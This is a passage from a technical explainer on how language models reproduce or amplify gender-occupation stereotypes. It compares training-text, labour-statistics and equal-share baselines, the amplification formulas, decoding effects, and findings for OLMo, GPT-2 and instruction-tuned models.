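The difficulty comes when the clues also appear separately. Suppose that the correct probability is 80% with "nurse" alone, with "maternity" alone and with both. A model that can only add one fixed push for each clue can't get all three right. The following table shows the predictions that minimise its average loss:

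| Sentences with both clues, for every 100 with each clue alone | P(she) with one clue | P(she) with both |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 87% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 1 | 80% | 94% |

When the combination is common, the model's fit is a compromise that underestimates "she" after one clue and overestimates it after two. Training barely corrects the error when the combination is rare, because it contributes so little to the average loss. In every row, the model's average probability for "she" over all sentences with "nurse" is exactly 80%, so checking its average calibration would not reveal these errors.

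A transformer can do more than add fixed pushes. A feed-forward layer can learn to detect when "nurse" and "maternity" are both present and reduce the log-odds. Attention can also help, because the weights within one head add up to one. A head that divides its attention between the two clues averages their pushes and gives 4:1, whereas two heads that each attend to only one clue would give 16:1 if nothing else corrected them.

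Which solution the model learns depends on the training examples. A common combination of clues produces many updates that correct the error, a rare one produces few, and one that never appears produces none, so the model has to rely on what it learned from each clue separately. This is a particular concern for test sentences with unusual pairs of occupations. The error can also go in the opposite direction, as it does for the single-clue sentences in the first row of the table. Double counting therefore doesn't imply that a model amplifies the stereotype overall.

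### Heads, layers and bias scores

If adding attention heads strengthened stereotypes, models with more heads should score higher on tests of bias. In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) trained 162 small transformers with 2, 4 or 6 layers and 4, 8 or 16 heads. They also trained 81 n-gram models, which predict each word by counting what followed the previous few words in the training text. Both kinds learned from the same samples of English Wikipedia from 2018, 2020 and 2024, about 1.5 million sentences per year. Some versions of the training data also included up to 1,000 stereotypical sentences written by GPT-4o.

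Kabir and colleagues tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 0.5 means no overall preference for the stereotype. They found no significant correlation between a model's score and its number of heads or layers, with correlations ranging from −0.24 to 0.28.

The training text had a clearer effect. Transformers with ordinary attention trained only on Wikipedia scored 0.34 on average with the 2018 text and 0.47 with the 2020 text. Adding all 1,000 stereotypical sentences, 0.07% of the data, raised the average over the three years from about 0.42 to 0.48. These sentences barely changed the n-gram models' scores. Experiments that retrained models on text with swapped pronouns also showed that training text can change a model's preferences.

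The lack of a correlation with heads and layers is weak evidence about gendered occupations. Most CrowS-Pairs examples concern race, religion, age or other categories, so an effect on occupations could easily disappear in the overall score.

The score also doesn't measure the size of each preference, so it wouldn't detect amplification from 2:1 to 20:1 on pairs where the model already preferred the stereotype.

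Most of the models had little stereotyping to amplify. When trained on Wikipedia alone, they preferred the less stereotypical sentence more often than not. They were tiny, with vectors of 128 numbers at each position, and took 20 to 30 minutes to train. Models with 12 to 14 million parameters averaged 0.51 on the same kind of text, compared with 0.43 for the small ones. Results from the small models may therefore not carry over even to slightly larger ones.

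Each correlation is calculated across 27 models. With so few, a correlation must be about 0.38 or stronger to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect could go undetected.

Kabir and colleagues compared ordinary attention with a sparse version, which had the higher average score in 22 of the 27 combinations of layers, heads and added sentences. They concluded that sparse attention reduced bias, because its scores were closer to 0.5 on average. But many of the scores were below 0.5, where moving closer means choosing the stereotypical sentence more often. They describe sparse attention in two ways, as a replacement for softmax that can set weights to zero and as a window of two tokens around each position, so it is unclear which change raised the scores.

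Even the smallest transformer had eight attention heads, enough for several of them to pass information about an occupation to a pronoun. Training adjusts all the heads in a model together to minimise the same loss.

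## Reproducing a stereotype and amplifying it

A model that minimized its training loss would reproduce the associations in its training text at their original strength. To show that a real model exaggerates them, researchers have to compare its output with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result.

### Three baselines for one occupation

Suppose that a model writes "she" for 25% of lawyers and "he" for 75%. With invented figures for the baselines, the comparison looks like this:

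| Baseline | Women's share | Model's log-odds minus the baseline's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 20% | +0.29 | Weakened |
| Labour statistics | 40% | −0.69 | Amplified |
| Equal shares | 50% | −1.10 | Amplified |

The training text is the right baseline for finding out what the model added to it. Comparing the model with labour statistics shows whether it would give readers a distorted picture of the profession, but not where the distortion arose. In this case the distortion came from the text, and the model slightly reduced it. If the baseline is equal shares of men and women, any preference counts as amplification, even in a model that matches the labour market exactly.

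Labour statistics also differ between countries. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) measures how far each image generator's output is from an even gender split and compares this with the same distance in US and global labour data. One generator, Gen-4, exaggerated the imbalance by 43.8% relative to the US data and 42.6% relative to the global data. These percentages depend heavily on how balanced the profession is. The invented model is 25 points from an even split and the workforce is 10 points from it, so the model's imbalance is 150% larger. If women held 48% of the jobs, the workforce would be 2 points from an even split, and the same model's imbalance would be 1,150% larger.

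Even a comparison with the training data can mislead if it uses the wrong part of the data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but in only 10% of the generated ones. However, many training captions stated the person's gender, unlike the prompts. Caption writers mentioned gender more often when it was unusual for the job. They did so in 68% of the captions for female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among the engineers whose captions contained no gendered word, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images.

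Across all the occupations, Stable Diffusion appeared to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points. This fell to 8.66 when Seshadri and colleagues left out captions with gendered words, and to 4.35 when they also selected the captions that most resembled the prompts.

The same problem can arise with pronouns. "The nurse said that" does not reveal the nurse's gender, so the matching baseline is text where nothing before the pronoun reveals it either. A count of all sentences with "nurse" and "he" would include "The male nurse said that he", where "male" already determines the pronoun.

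### A formula for amplification

The most influential formula also comes from work on images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained models to label the activities, objects and people in photographs. (The same five researchers published WinoBias a year later.) Their bias score is the share of a gender g among the people who appear with an activity or object o:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

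Here c is the number of images with that combination. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the model's labels for new images, so the amplification for cooking is 0.18. The overall measure adds up these differences and divides by the number of activities or objects, |O|:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ [b_model(o, g) − b_train(o, g)]

The sum includes only the pairs for which b_train is above one half, so each activity counts once, for the gender that is more common in the training data. The mean amplification was 0.050 across 212 activities, and 0.072 across those in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people in the training images. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

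The formula assumes that the new images come from the same distribution as the training images. Prompts such as "The nurse said that" don't meet this condition.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found further problems, including the cut-off of one half. In the image collection it re-examined, 56% of the people pictured with ovens were men, so the formula treats ovens as associated with men. But men made up about 71% of the people in the whole collection, so ovens were actually associated with women. The model lowered the share of men pictured with ovens by 10 percentage points, which exaggerated the association with women, but the formula recorded this as a reduction in bias.

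Pronoun counts from text would cause the same error. In the WebText sample, stereotypically female jobs appeared with male pronouns about twice as often as with female ones. The formula would classify these jobs as male, so a model that wrote "he" even more often after "nurse" would count as amplifying the stereotype.

The formula also combines two kinds of mistake. Men's share of the images with keyboards rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the model's labels. This could happen because the model wrongly labels images of men as containing keyboards, or because it wrongly labels people with keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky compared the predictions with the correct labels. The model predicted keyboards in 0.20% of the images of men, when the true figure was 0.32%, but it labelled 78% of the people with keyboards as men, when the true figure was 70%. The amplification therefore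 came from how it predicted gender.

### Directional bias amplification

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement gives a separate result for each direction. With a for a gender and t for an occupation, it is:

BiasAmp = 1/(|A||T|) Σ [yΔ − (1 − y)Δ]

|A| and |T| are the numbers of genders and occupations, and the sum covers every combination. The value of y is 1 if P(a, t) > P(a)P(t) in the baseline, and 0 otherwise. This is the same as asking whether the pointwise mutual information is positive, so a general surplus of men no longer makes every job look male. When y is 0, the minus sign means that making an already unlikely pronoun even less likely counts as amplification.

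Δ is the difference between the model and the baseline:

- From occupation to gender: Δ = P(model predicts a | t) − P(a | t)
- From gender to occupation: Δ = P(model predicts t | a) − P(t | a)

"The nurse said that" tests the direction from occupation to gender, and "He is a" tests the direction from gender to occupation.

In the new formula, increases for some occupations can cancel decreases for others, so Wang and Russakovsky suggest reporting the individual pairs too. They also warn against comparing the formula's values for the two directions. The formula also needs correct answers to compare with the model's. Researchers can check whether a photograph contains a keyboard, but no pronoun is correct for a nurse whose gender is unknown, so they have to choose a baseline.

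To show how much this choice matters, Wang and Russakovsky tested BERT with FitBERT, a tool for filling in blanks. They used 32 of the WinoBias occupations and 20 templates, such as "[he/she] is a good [occupation]". They hid either the pronoun or the occupation and recorded the probabilities that BERT gave to the possible words. The model's outputs were the same in every row of this table:

| Baseline | Occupation to pronoun | Pronoun to occupation |
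|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | 0.137 | 0.008 |
| Equal shares of "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 | 0.006 |
| Co-occurrence in Wikipedia | 0.037 | −0.000 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 | −0.009 |

When predicting a pronoun from an occupation, BERT amplified the stereotype compared with an even split between the pronouns, but weakened it compared with the labour market. The figures imply that BERT gave the stereotypical pronoun about 64% of the probability on average, while the majority gender held about 76% of these jobs.

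The Wikipedia result is the closest to a comparison with training text, but it is uncertain. Its margin of error is 0.031, almost as large as the estimate, and Wikipedia was only part of BERT's training data. The counts also include gendered words that refer to someone else. Wang and Russakovsky intended the test to show how the baseline changes the result, not to measure BERT precisely.

Compared with the labour statistics, BERT was skewed towards "he" overall. This skew strengthened the stereotype for some occupations and weakened it for others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the average.

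### A shift towards "he" and a wider gap between jobs

A model can differ from its training text by preferring "he" more after every occupation, or by exaggerating the differences between occupations. A graph can separate these effects. Each occupation is a point, with the log-odds of "she" over "he" in the text on the horizontal axis and the model's log-odds on the vertical axis. A straight line through the points has the form:

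model log-odds = a + b × text log-odds

If the model reproduces the text exactly, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A negative intercept with a slope of 1 means the model has increased the masculine default by the same amount for every job. A slope above 1 means the model has widened the gaps between jobs.

Here is an invented example of each. In the first model, a is −0.69, which halves the odds of "she" after every occupation. In the second, b is 1.5.

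| | "She" in the text | Model with a shift (a = −0.69, b = 1) | Model with a wider gap (a = 0, b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80% | 67% | 89% |
| Cook | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Engineer | 20% | 11% | 11% |

Both models write "she" for 11% of engineers, so a test on engineers alone could not distinguish them. The results for nurses differ, because the shift lowers the share of "she" and the wider gap raises it.

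Common measures of amplification capture only part of this. Thaler and colleagues define amplification as the average change in women's share from the text to the model's output. This is −13 percentage points for the model with a shift, but zero for the model with a wider gap, because the increase for nurses cancels the decrease for engineers. The formula from *Men Also Like Shopping* gives 0.059 for the wider gap but only −0.015 for the shift, because the shift strengthens the stereotype of engineers and weakens that of nurses. Two studies of the same model could therefore apply different measures correctly and reach opposite conclusions about amplification.

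Wang and Russakovsky found that the model from the 2017 study labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true share was 71.2%. When they adjusted the cut-off for labelling someone a man so that the overall share was correct, the measured amplification for objects fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Nearly all of it had therefore come from a general tendency to predict men.

A shift can also favour women. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked versions of the open model OLMo 3 for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 3.14 times as high in the final version as in the base model. The odds were still more than a thousand times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter. However, the regression behind these figures assumes that further training multiplied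 the odds by the same factor for every occupation, so it cannot show whether the gap between occupations grew or shrank.

The slope can be hard to estimate. The log-odds are infinite for an occupation that appears with only one pronoun, so researchers have to drop such occupations or adjust their counts. Random errors in the text counts also make the fitted line too flat, because the occupations with the most extreme counts are partly extreme by chance, and the model's predictions for them look moderate in comparison. A slope slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model has not widened the gap.

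### How the choice of words can amplify a preference

A language model produces a probability for each possible next word, and a separate procedure called decoding uses these probabilities to choose one. If a program draws words at random according to the probabilities, the proportions of pronouns across many texts will match the model's preference. Many programs use other decoding methods, which can strengthen the preference without any change to the model.

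Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word. If the model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%, the output contains "he" every time.

Temperature is a number, T, by which the program divides all the logits before the softmax. For two words, this gives:

new odds = (original odds)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.7, odds of 70 to 30 become (7/3)^(1/0.7), or about 3.36 to 1, which is 77% to 23%. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a higher temperature moves them closer to even.

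Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, adds up the probabilities of the most likely words until they reach a limit p, discards the rest and draws from those that remain. Suppose p is 0.9 and two pronouns are the only possible words. If their probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08, the more likely pronoun reaches the limit by itself and the other is discarded. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, both remain and their proportions don't change.

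| Model's preference | Temperature 0.7 | Top-p 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 / 49 | 51 / 49 | 51 / 49 | 100 / 0 |
| 70 / 30 | 77 / 23 | 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 |
| 92 / 8 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

In a real model, words other than the pronouns also receive some of the probability. This doesn't affect the calculation for temperature, because the odds between two words depend only on their own logits. It does matter for top-p sampling, which discards a pronoun only if the words more probable than it add up to at least 90%. GPT-2 gave "he" only 3.1% after "The nurse said that", so whether top-p sampling would keep "he" depends on how the model divided the 74.5% it gave to other words. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) also covers top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable words regardless of their total probability.

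A temperature of 0.7 multiplies the model's log-odds by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, including any part that comes from a masculine default. On the graph of log-odds, with the model's probabilities on the horizontal axis, this gives a line through zero with a slope of 1.43.

Greedy decoding can even remove the differences between occupations by producing the masculine pronoun for all of them. If a model gave "she" a probability of 40% after "nurse" and 5% after "engineer", relative to "he", a greedy program would write "he" for both.

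### Measurements of the effect of decoding

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared random sampling with beam search, which keeps several partial sentences at each step and looks for the most probable complete one. In translations from German to English, sampling produced "she" in 35% of the cases where the correct translation contained it, while beam search did so in only 4%.

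That difference exaggerates the effect of decoding, because the two systems were not equally trained. Beam search usually produces better translations, so Roberts and colleagues stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data to make the overall quality equal. A model trained so briefly may rely more on the overall frequency of "he".

The results for fully trained models are more convincing. Lower temperatures and beam search increased the share of whichever gender was more common in the training text. This favoured male pronouns in translations into English, but the female form in translations into German, where "sie" is very common because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". A general preference for men could not explain both results. The networks were convolutional, an older design without the transformer's layers of self-attention, so this kind of amplification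 does not require a transformer.

*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured the intercept and slope directly for 60 occupations in diffusion language models. These models start with a row of hidden words and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. The baseline was the model's own probability that a story's main character was a woman, so any difference from it came from decoding.

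At a temperature of 0.5 with top-p sampling at 0.9, the default method of the model LLaDA had a slope of 1.80, and a similar method in another model, Dream, had a slope of 2.97. These methods draw a word for every hidden position and keep the words with the highest probabilities. If the model draws "she" where "he" is more likely, it will probably discard the word and draw again later. When Che and colleagues chose the positions without regard to the words drawn, the slopes fell to 1.53 and 2.33. With this second method, LLaDA's slope fell roughly in proportion to 1/T as the temperature T rose, as the formula predicts.

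The same experiment also showed a shift towards men. For occupations where LLaDA's own probabilities were balanced between women and men, both methods produced a share of female characters about 14 percentage points below half. For managers, LLaDA gave women a probability of 66%, but only 21% of the stories were about a woman. A slope above 1 cannot turn a majority into a minority, so this reversal required a shift. Che and colleagues traced part of the shift to the order of writing. When the model started with the positions where its predictions were most confident, the surrounding text tended to favour a man before any pronoun appeared.

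The effect was small in Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right language model, where greedy decoding raised women's share of the main characters from 78.6% to 81.7%. But these figures combine all occupations, and increases for some jobs can cancel decreases for others, so the small change doesn't rule out a steep slope.

Two other studies give partial evidence that lower temperatures strengthen gender associations in a model's output. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. When no earlier pronoun influenced the choice, the model's pronouns correlated less with cultural stereotypes at the higher temperature. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of the genders that models associate with places, describes low temperatures widening the gap between "man" and "woman" even when a model gave the two words nearly equal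 probabilities.

Results for longer texts are mixed. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reports disproportionately large differences between groups when GPT-2 used greedy decoding, although it generated only one text per prompt. In *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021), beam search and greedy decoding scored lower than top-k and top-p sampling on a bias measure based on how often words co-occur with gendered terms. They also produced less varied text, which may have left fewer words to associate with either gender. Thaler and colleagues found that decoding made little practical difference to women's share in OLMo's output.

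Amplification from decoding can also enter the training text of later models. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, who can't be told apart by sight. A program that always picks the most probable label will call all of them nurses, while one that samples will keep the original proportions. If people post the first program's labels online and developers train the next model on them, the doctors gradually disappear from the data.

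Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on this process. If each round adds m examples from people and k from the current model, and no model's bias differs from that of its own training data by more than δ, then the bias never moves further than δ(m + k)/m from that of the original human data. The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model examples, and 10δ with nine model examples for every human one. A later model could match its own training text, and so show no amplification relative to it, because the text would already contain the earlier exaggeration.

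## Do models exceed their training text and the labour market?

Comparing a model with its training text requires access to that text, which most developers keep private. But OLMo 7B's training text, Dolma, is public, and so is the data for two instruction-tuned versions of the model. Thaler and colleagues could therefore study the same 220 occupations in the text and in all three models.

### OLMo 7B and its training text

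They wrote 23 prompts for the base model, all unfinished sentences such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and "The negligent [occupation] fails at". Thirteen were neutral, five described a good worker and five described a bad one. For every occupation and prompt, they generated 50 texts with each of four decoding methods: plain sampling at a temperature of 1, top-k sampling from the 40 most likely words, top-p sampling with a limit of 0.9, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7. This produced about a million texts per model and just over three million in total.

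Thaler and colleagues counted a text as male or female if it had gendered words from only one list, and discarded the rest. They then measured how far the results were from an even split, using the same score as for Dolma (0 for half and half, 0.5 for entirely one gender). They also measured how far women's share had moved from their share in the training text.

| | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share |
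|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After supervised tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| After preference tuning | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

Supervised tuning trains the base model on example answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

The score has no sign, so a model can reverse the text's lean without changing the score. The final model and the text both score 0.25, but the second column shows that the text leans towards men and the model towards women.

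In the base model, women's share fell in 21 of the 22 sectors. The exception was cleaning, where it rose by 2.7 points.

### A stronger stereotype or a stronger masculine default

Between the text and the base model, the score for architecture and engineering rose from 0.31 to 0.38, and the score for personal care fell from 0.08 to 0.02. By this measure, stereotyping increased in engineering and decreased in personal care. Women's share fell in both, because engineering leaned male in the text and personal care leaned female. The following shares come from adding the scores to 50% or subtracting them from it. The changes they imply are within about four points of the published changes in women's share.

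| Sector | Women's share in Dolma | Base model | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 10% | 32% |
| Engineering | 19% | 12% | 70% |
| Management | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| Life and social science | 26% | 22% | 81% |
| Personal care | 58% | 52% | 77% |

The base model shifted both engineering and personal care towards men, but the shift in engineering was larger when measured in log-odds. The log-odds of a woman fell by 0.54 in engineering and 0.24 in personal care, so the gap between the two sectors grew from 1.77 to 2.07. In percentage points the two shifts were about equal, which on its own would suggest only a stronger masculine default.

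A straight line fitted to the log-odds of all 22 sectors has a slope of about 1.3 and an intercept of about −0.15. The intercept means that a sector with an even split in the text would have about 46% women in the output, which suggests a stronger masculine default. The slope means that the gaps between sectors grew by about 30%. Since most sectors leaned male in the text, the slope also lowers women's share in most of them and accounts for more of the average fall than the intercept does.

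The measurement method may explain some or all of this. In Dolma, Thaler and colleagues counted every gendered word in a sentence that mentioned the occupation. They describe discarding mixed texts, which contain both male and female words, only for the models' output. Suppose that 20% of the engineers in a corpus are women, that each passage contains one gendered word for the engineer, and that a third of the passages contain a second gendered word for someone else, equally likely to be a man or a woman. Counting all the words gives a female share of 27.5%, while discarding the mixed passages gives 20%. A model that reproduced this corpus perfectly would appear to lower women's share by 7.5 points, and the apparent slope would be 1.43.

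These numbers are invented, and real texts differ in how often they mention a second person. But the artefact is as large as the effect Thaler and colleagues measured. Applying the same rule to both the corpus and the output would settle the question.

They also checked whether the decoding method and the type of prompt affected women's share. Both had statistically significant effects, but together they explained less than 3% of the variation in each model. An odd choice of prompt is therefore unlikely to have produced the general lean towards men. The result is weaker evidence about the gaps between occupations, because opposite changes in male and female jobs would largely cancel out in this regression.

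### GPT-2 and the chatbots of 2023

Studies that compare models with labour statistics don't need the training text, so there are many more of them. An early one, *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021), tested the smallest GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face. The researchers collected 396,000 completions of prompts such as "The woman works as a", some of which also mentioned ethnicity, religion or another characteristic, and compared the jobs with US labour statistics for 2019.

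For a given job, GPT-2's gender split was less extreme than the labour market's. On average, it overestimated women's share by 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they held less than a quarter of the positions, and underestimated it by 6.5 points where they held more than three quarters. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people write more about exceptions, such as male nurses, than about typical cases. One would also expect some moderation from any imperfect predictor, since its estimate for a job that is 98% male has little room to err further towards men.

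The variety of jobs suggested the opposite. Eight occupations made up half of GPT-2's answers for women, compared with 16 for men. The five most common jobs for women, led by waitress and nurse, made up 41% of the answers, although the five most common jobs of American women employ only 17% of them. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. GPT-2 could therefore be fairly accurate about the share of nurses who are women while still assigning nursing to far too many women.

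Kirk and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts about men and women and then rescaled the results to match the workforce. This method is sensible for comparing jobs, but it removes any general preference for men, so the study cannot show whether GPT-2 had a masculine default.

Kotek and colleagues studied four language models published in 2023. They wrote 15 sentence patterns in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, as in "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", and asked who was late. Swapping the workers and the pronoun gave 60 sentences, which they gave to each model three times. With "she", the models were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation as the male one. With "he", they were 3.4 times as likely to choose the male one. Only 5% of the answers mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous.

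The models' choices agreed better with people's ratings of how male or female a job seems than with US labour statistics. For "he", the rank correlation was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics. For "she", the correlations were much closer, at 0.49 and 0.46. Kotek and colleagues also concluded that the models exaggerated the stereotype for women, because the models chose male occupations for "she" less often, and female ones more often, than expected from either the ratings or the statistics. They found no such effect for "he".

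That conclusion depends on comparing a choice between two people with the share of women in one job. If 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors were women, and each were equally likely to be late, "she" would be the nurse with a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. A model that used these probabilities and always named the more likely person would choose the nurse every time. The models gave the same answer in all three attempts about 90% of the time, so their choices probably resembled greedy decoding more than sampling in proportion to the probabilities. The experiment shows that the models relied on the stereotype, but the ratio of 6.8 doesn't measure how strongly they associated the jobs with gender.

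### Later models and the choice of task

How a researcher asks the question can change the direction of the result. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Döll, Döhring and Müller, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Google models chose pronouns for 45 occupations in 20 sentences. In one task, the models continued a sentence such as "The cashier received compliments for". In another, they saw the complete sentence with "his" and with "her" and picked the more likely version.

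Döll and colleagues fitted lines to GPT-4o's answers. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, these lines imply that GPT-4o would use a female pronoun in about 40% of the sentences it continued, but choose the female version in about 85% of the comparisons. All four models leaned towards women in the comparison task. Döll and colleagues concluded that the prompting method mattered more than the model.

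All the slopes were below 1, but this may not mean that the models narrowed the gaps between occupations, as it normally would. The lines were fitted to percentages, which cannot go above 100. A strong skew towards women flattens such a line, because the percentages for jobs that women already dominate can rise only slightly.

A larger comparison, *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) by van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, used log-odds and found wider gaps. The researchers asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers in 41 occupations, including name, age and gender, and compared more than 1.5 million profiles with US labour figures for 2023. The models usually gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. Plotted against the labour figures, women's share in the profiles formed an S-shaped curve for all four models, which corresponds to a slope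 well above 1 in log-odds. The share stayed low for male-dominated jobs, rose steeply for more mixed jobs and levelled off near 100%.

Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a pattern shared by models from three countries has a common structural source. The profiles don't show what that source is. The companies' default decoding settings may have strengthened a moderate preference, or the models may already have given one gender a probability close to 100%. The second explanation is plausible for chatbots, because training after the next-token stage can make a model overconfident.

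More recently, *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined 10,000 invented people from each of 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Women clustered in creative and caring work in every model, though much more strongly in some than in others. Non-binary people had the narrowest range of jobs. In most models they worked mainly in creative fields, but GPT-5 mini put 41% of them in IT.

A strong gender association doesn't affect every task a model performs. *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* (Morehouse, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 linked surgeons with men and nurses with women, but rated men's and women's job application letters equally.

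### More women in a similar order

Since instruction tuning became standard, models have often put too many women in their stories. In the clearest example, *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations. The researchers inferred the main character's gender from the full name, which the prompt required. Each model wrote 75 openings per occupation.

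Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the characters, depending on the model. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. The first version of the study, *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives* (2025), covered six models and 100 occupations. It found 58 occupations with at least 80% women and five with at least 80% men.

The order of the occupations stayed close to the stereotype. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs by the proportion of men in the stories and compared that order with rankings based on human ratings and labour statistics. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of jobs and 0 when they agree and disagree on equal numbers of pairs. For GPT-4o mini, tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.59 with the statistics. The rankings from all ten models were closer to the ratings than to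 the statistics.

A model can overrepresent women and still rank occupations in a stereotyped order. Suppose a model makes 80% of nurses and 20% of engineers women, and further training adds 2 to the log-odds of a woman in every job. The shares become 97% and 65%. Engineers are now mostly women, but the ranking and the gap in log-odds are unchanged. The gap in percentage points has shrunk from 60 to 32, so a test based only on percentages would show a large reduction in stereotyping.

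The closer match with human ratings may partly come from how labour statistics group jobs. The statistics put some jobs, such as writer and author, in one category, while the ratings treat them separately. The statistics therefore cannot rank these jobs against each other, which tends to lower their agreement with any detailed ranking.

After preference tuning, the stereotype about engineers and scientists mostly disappeared from OLMo 7B's output, but the stereotype of manual work as men's work remained. Women's share rose by 51 points in engineering and 52 in life and social science, but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. Scientists were then more likely to be women than personal care workers were, the reverse of their order in the training text. The gap in log-odds between construction and personal care was 2.2, almost the same as in Dolma.

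The intermediate version of OLMo is harder to interpret because its published results are inconsistent. Women's share in administrative support was 40% in Dolma and rose by 16 points to 56%, which should give a distance of 0.06 from an even split, but the published score is 0.24. Both tuned versions also received instructions such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]", while the base model had to finish a sentence. A request for a profile might produce more women even from the same model, so the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the prompt.

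Gadhia and colleagues separated the stages more finely in OLMo 3, although they had to change the prompt after the base model. Compared with the base model, the odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The first increase was the largest, but the new prompt could have affected it. The three tuned versions all received the same prompt, so the prompt change cannot explain the later rise from 2.31 to 3.14. However, the 95% confidence intervals for those two figures (1.72 to 3.11 and 2.14 to 4.62) overlap considerably.

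In nearly all of 84 candidate occupations, the base version of OLMo 3 already wrote about more women than labour statistics suggest, so its surplus of women did not start with instruction tuning. The base version of OLMo 7B leaned towards men, but the two models learned from different text and received different prompts. Gadhia and colleagues told OLMo 3 to fill in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity", which may have led it to choose a gender deliberately instead of just continuing a sentence.

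Lower temperatures also raised the share of women, as they would for whichever gender was in the majority. Mentioning a university degree in the prompt roughly doubled the odds that the person was a woman, so the models were not relying on the occupation alone.

Instruction tuning can also preserve the ranking of groups on measures that do not involve pronouns. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compares the level of expertise that models associate with different groups. Tuning generally raised the scores but changed the ranking very little.

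### What the tuning data explain

Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to instruction tuning, which developers may have used to correct an older imbalance. They base this on a comparison with the largest GPT-2, which made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 is also several years older and was trained on different text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning.

Thaler and colleagues found that 61% of the gendered words near occupations in the supervised tuning examples were male and 39% female, a more even balance than in Dolma. They suggest that this could explain why the tuned model wrote about more women.

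The tuning data could explain a move towards an even split, but the results by sector don't match it. In installation and repair, 52% of the gendered words in the tuning examples were female. If the model had simply learned these frequencies, women's share in its output would have been about 29 points higher than in Dolma, but it was 3 points lower. In computing, 72% of the gendered words were male, and women's share rose by 18 points instead of the expected 10 or so.

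The data for OLMo 3 are no better an explanation. Gadhia and colleagues counted gendered words in OLMo 3's 2.1 million supervised examples and found 7.7% more female words than male ones. If the model copied that overall ratio, the odds of a woman would rise by a factor of about 1.08, far below 2.31. The examples that mentioned the study's 15 occupations mostly associated them with men.

Preference tuning can push a model towards women even when both the preferred and rejected answers contain more male words. For OLMo 7B, the preferred answers leaned male by 12.8% and the rejected ones by 20.4%. A model trained only to imitate the preferred answers would still lean male, but preference tuning rewards the difference between the two sets. Nothing in the objective requires the model to stop at the proportions in the preferred answers. Thaler and colleagues suggest this mechanism but did not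 test it, for example by balancing the pairs and training again.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences, on Winogender. It found no common direction of bias, although the models' training data partly overlapped. If people's preferences generally favoured women, the models should lean that way too. One of the five was almost neutral on Winogender but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, another test of bias.

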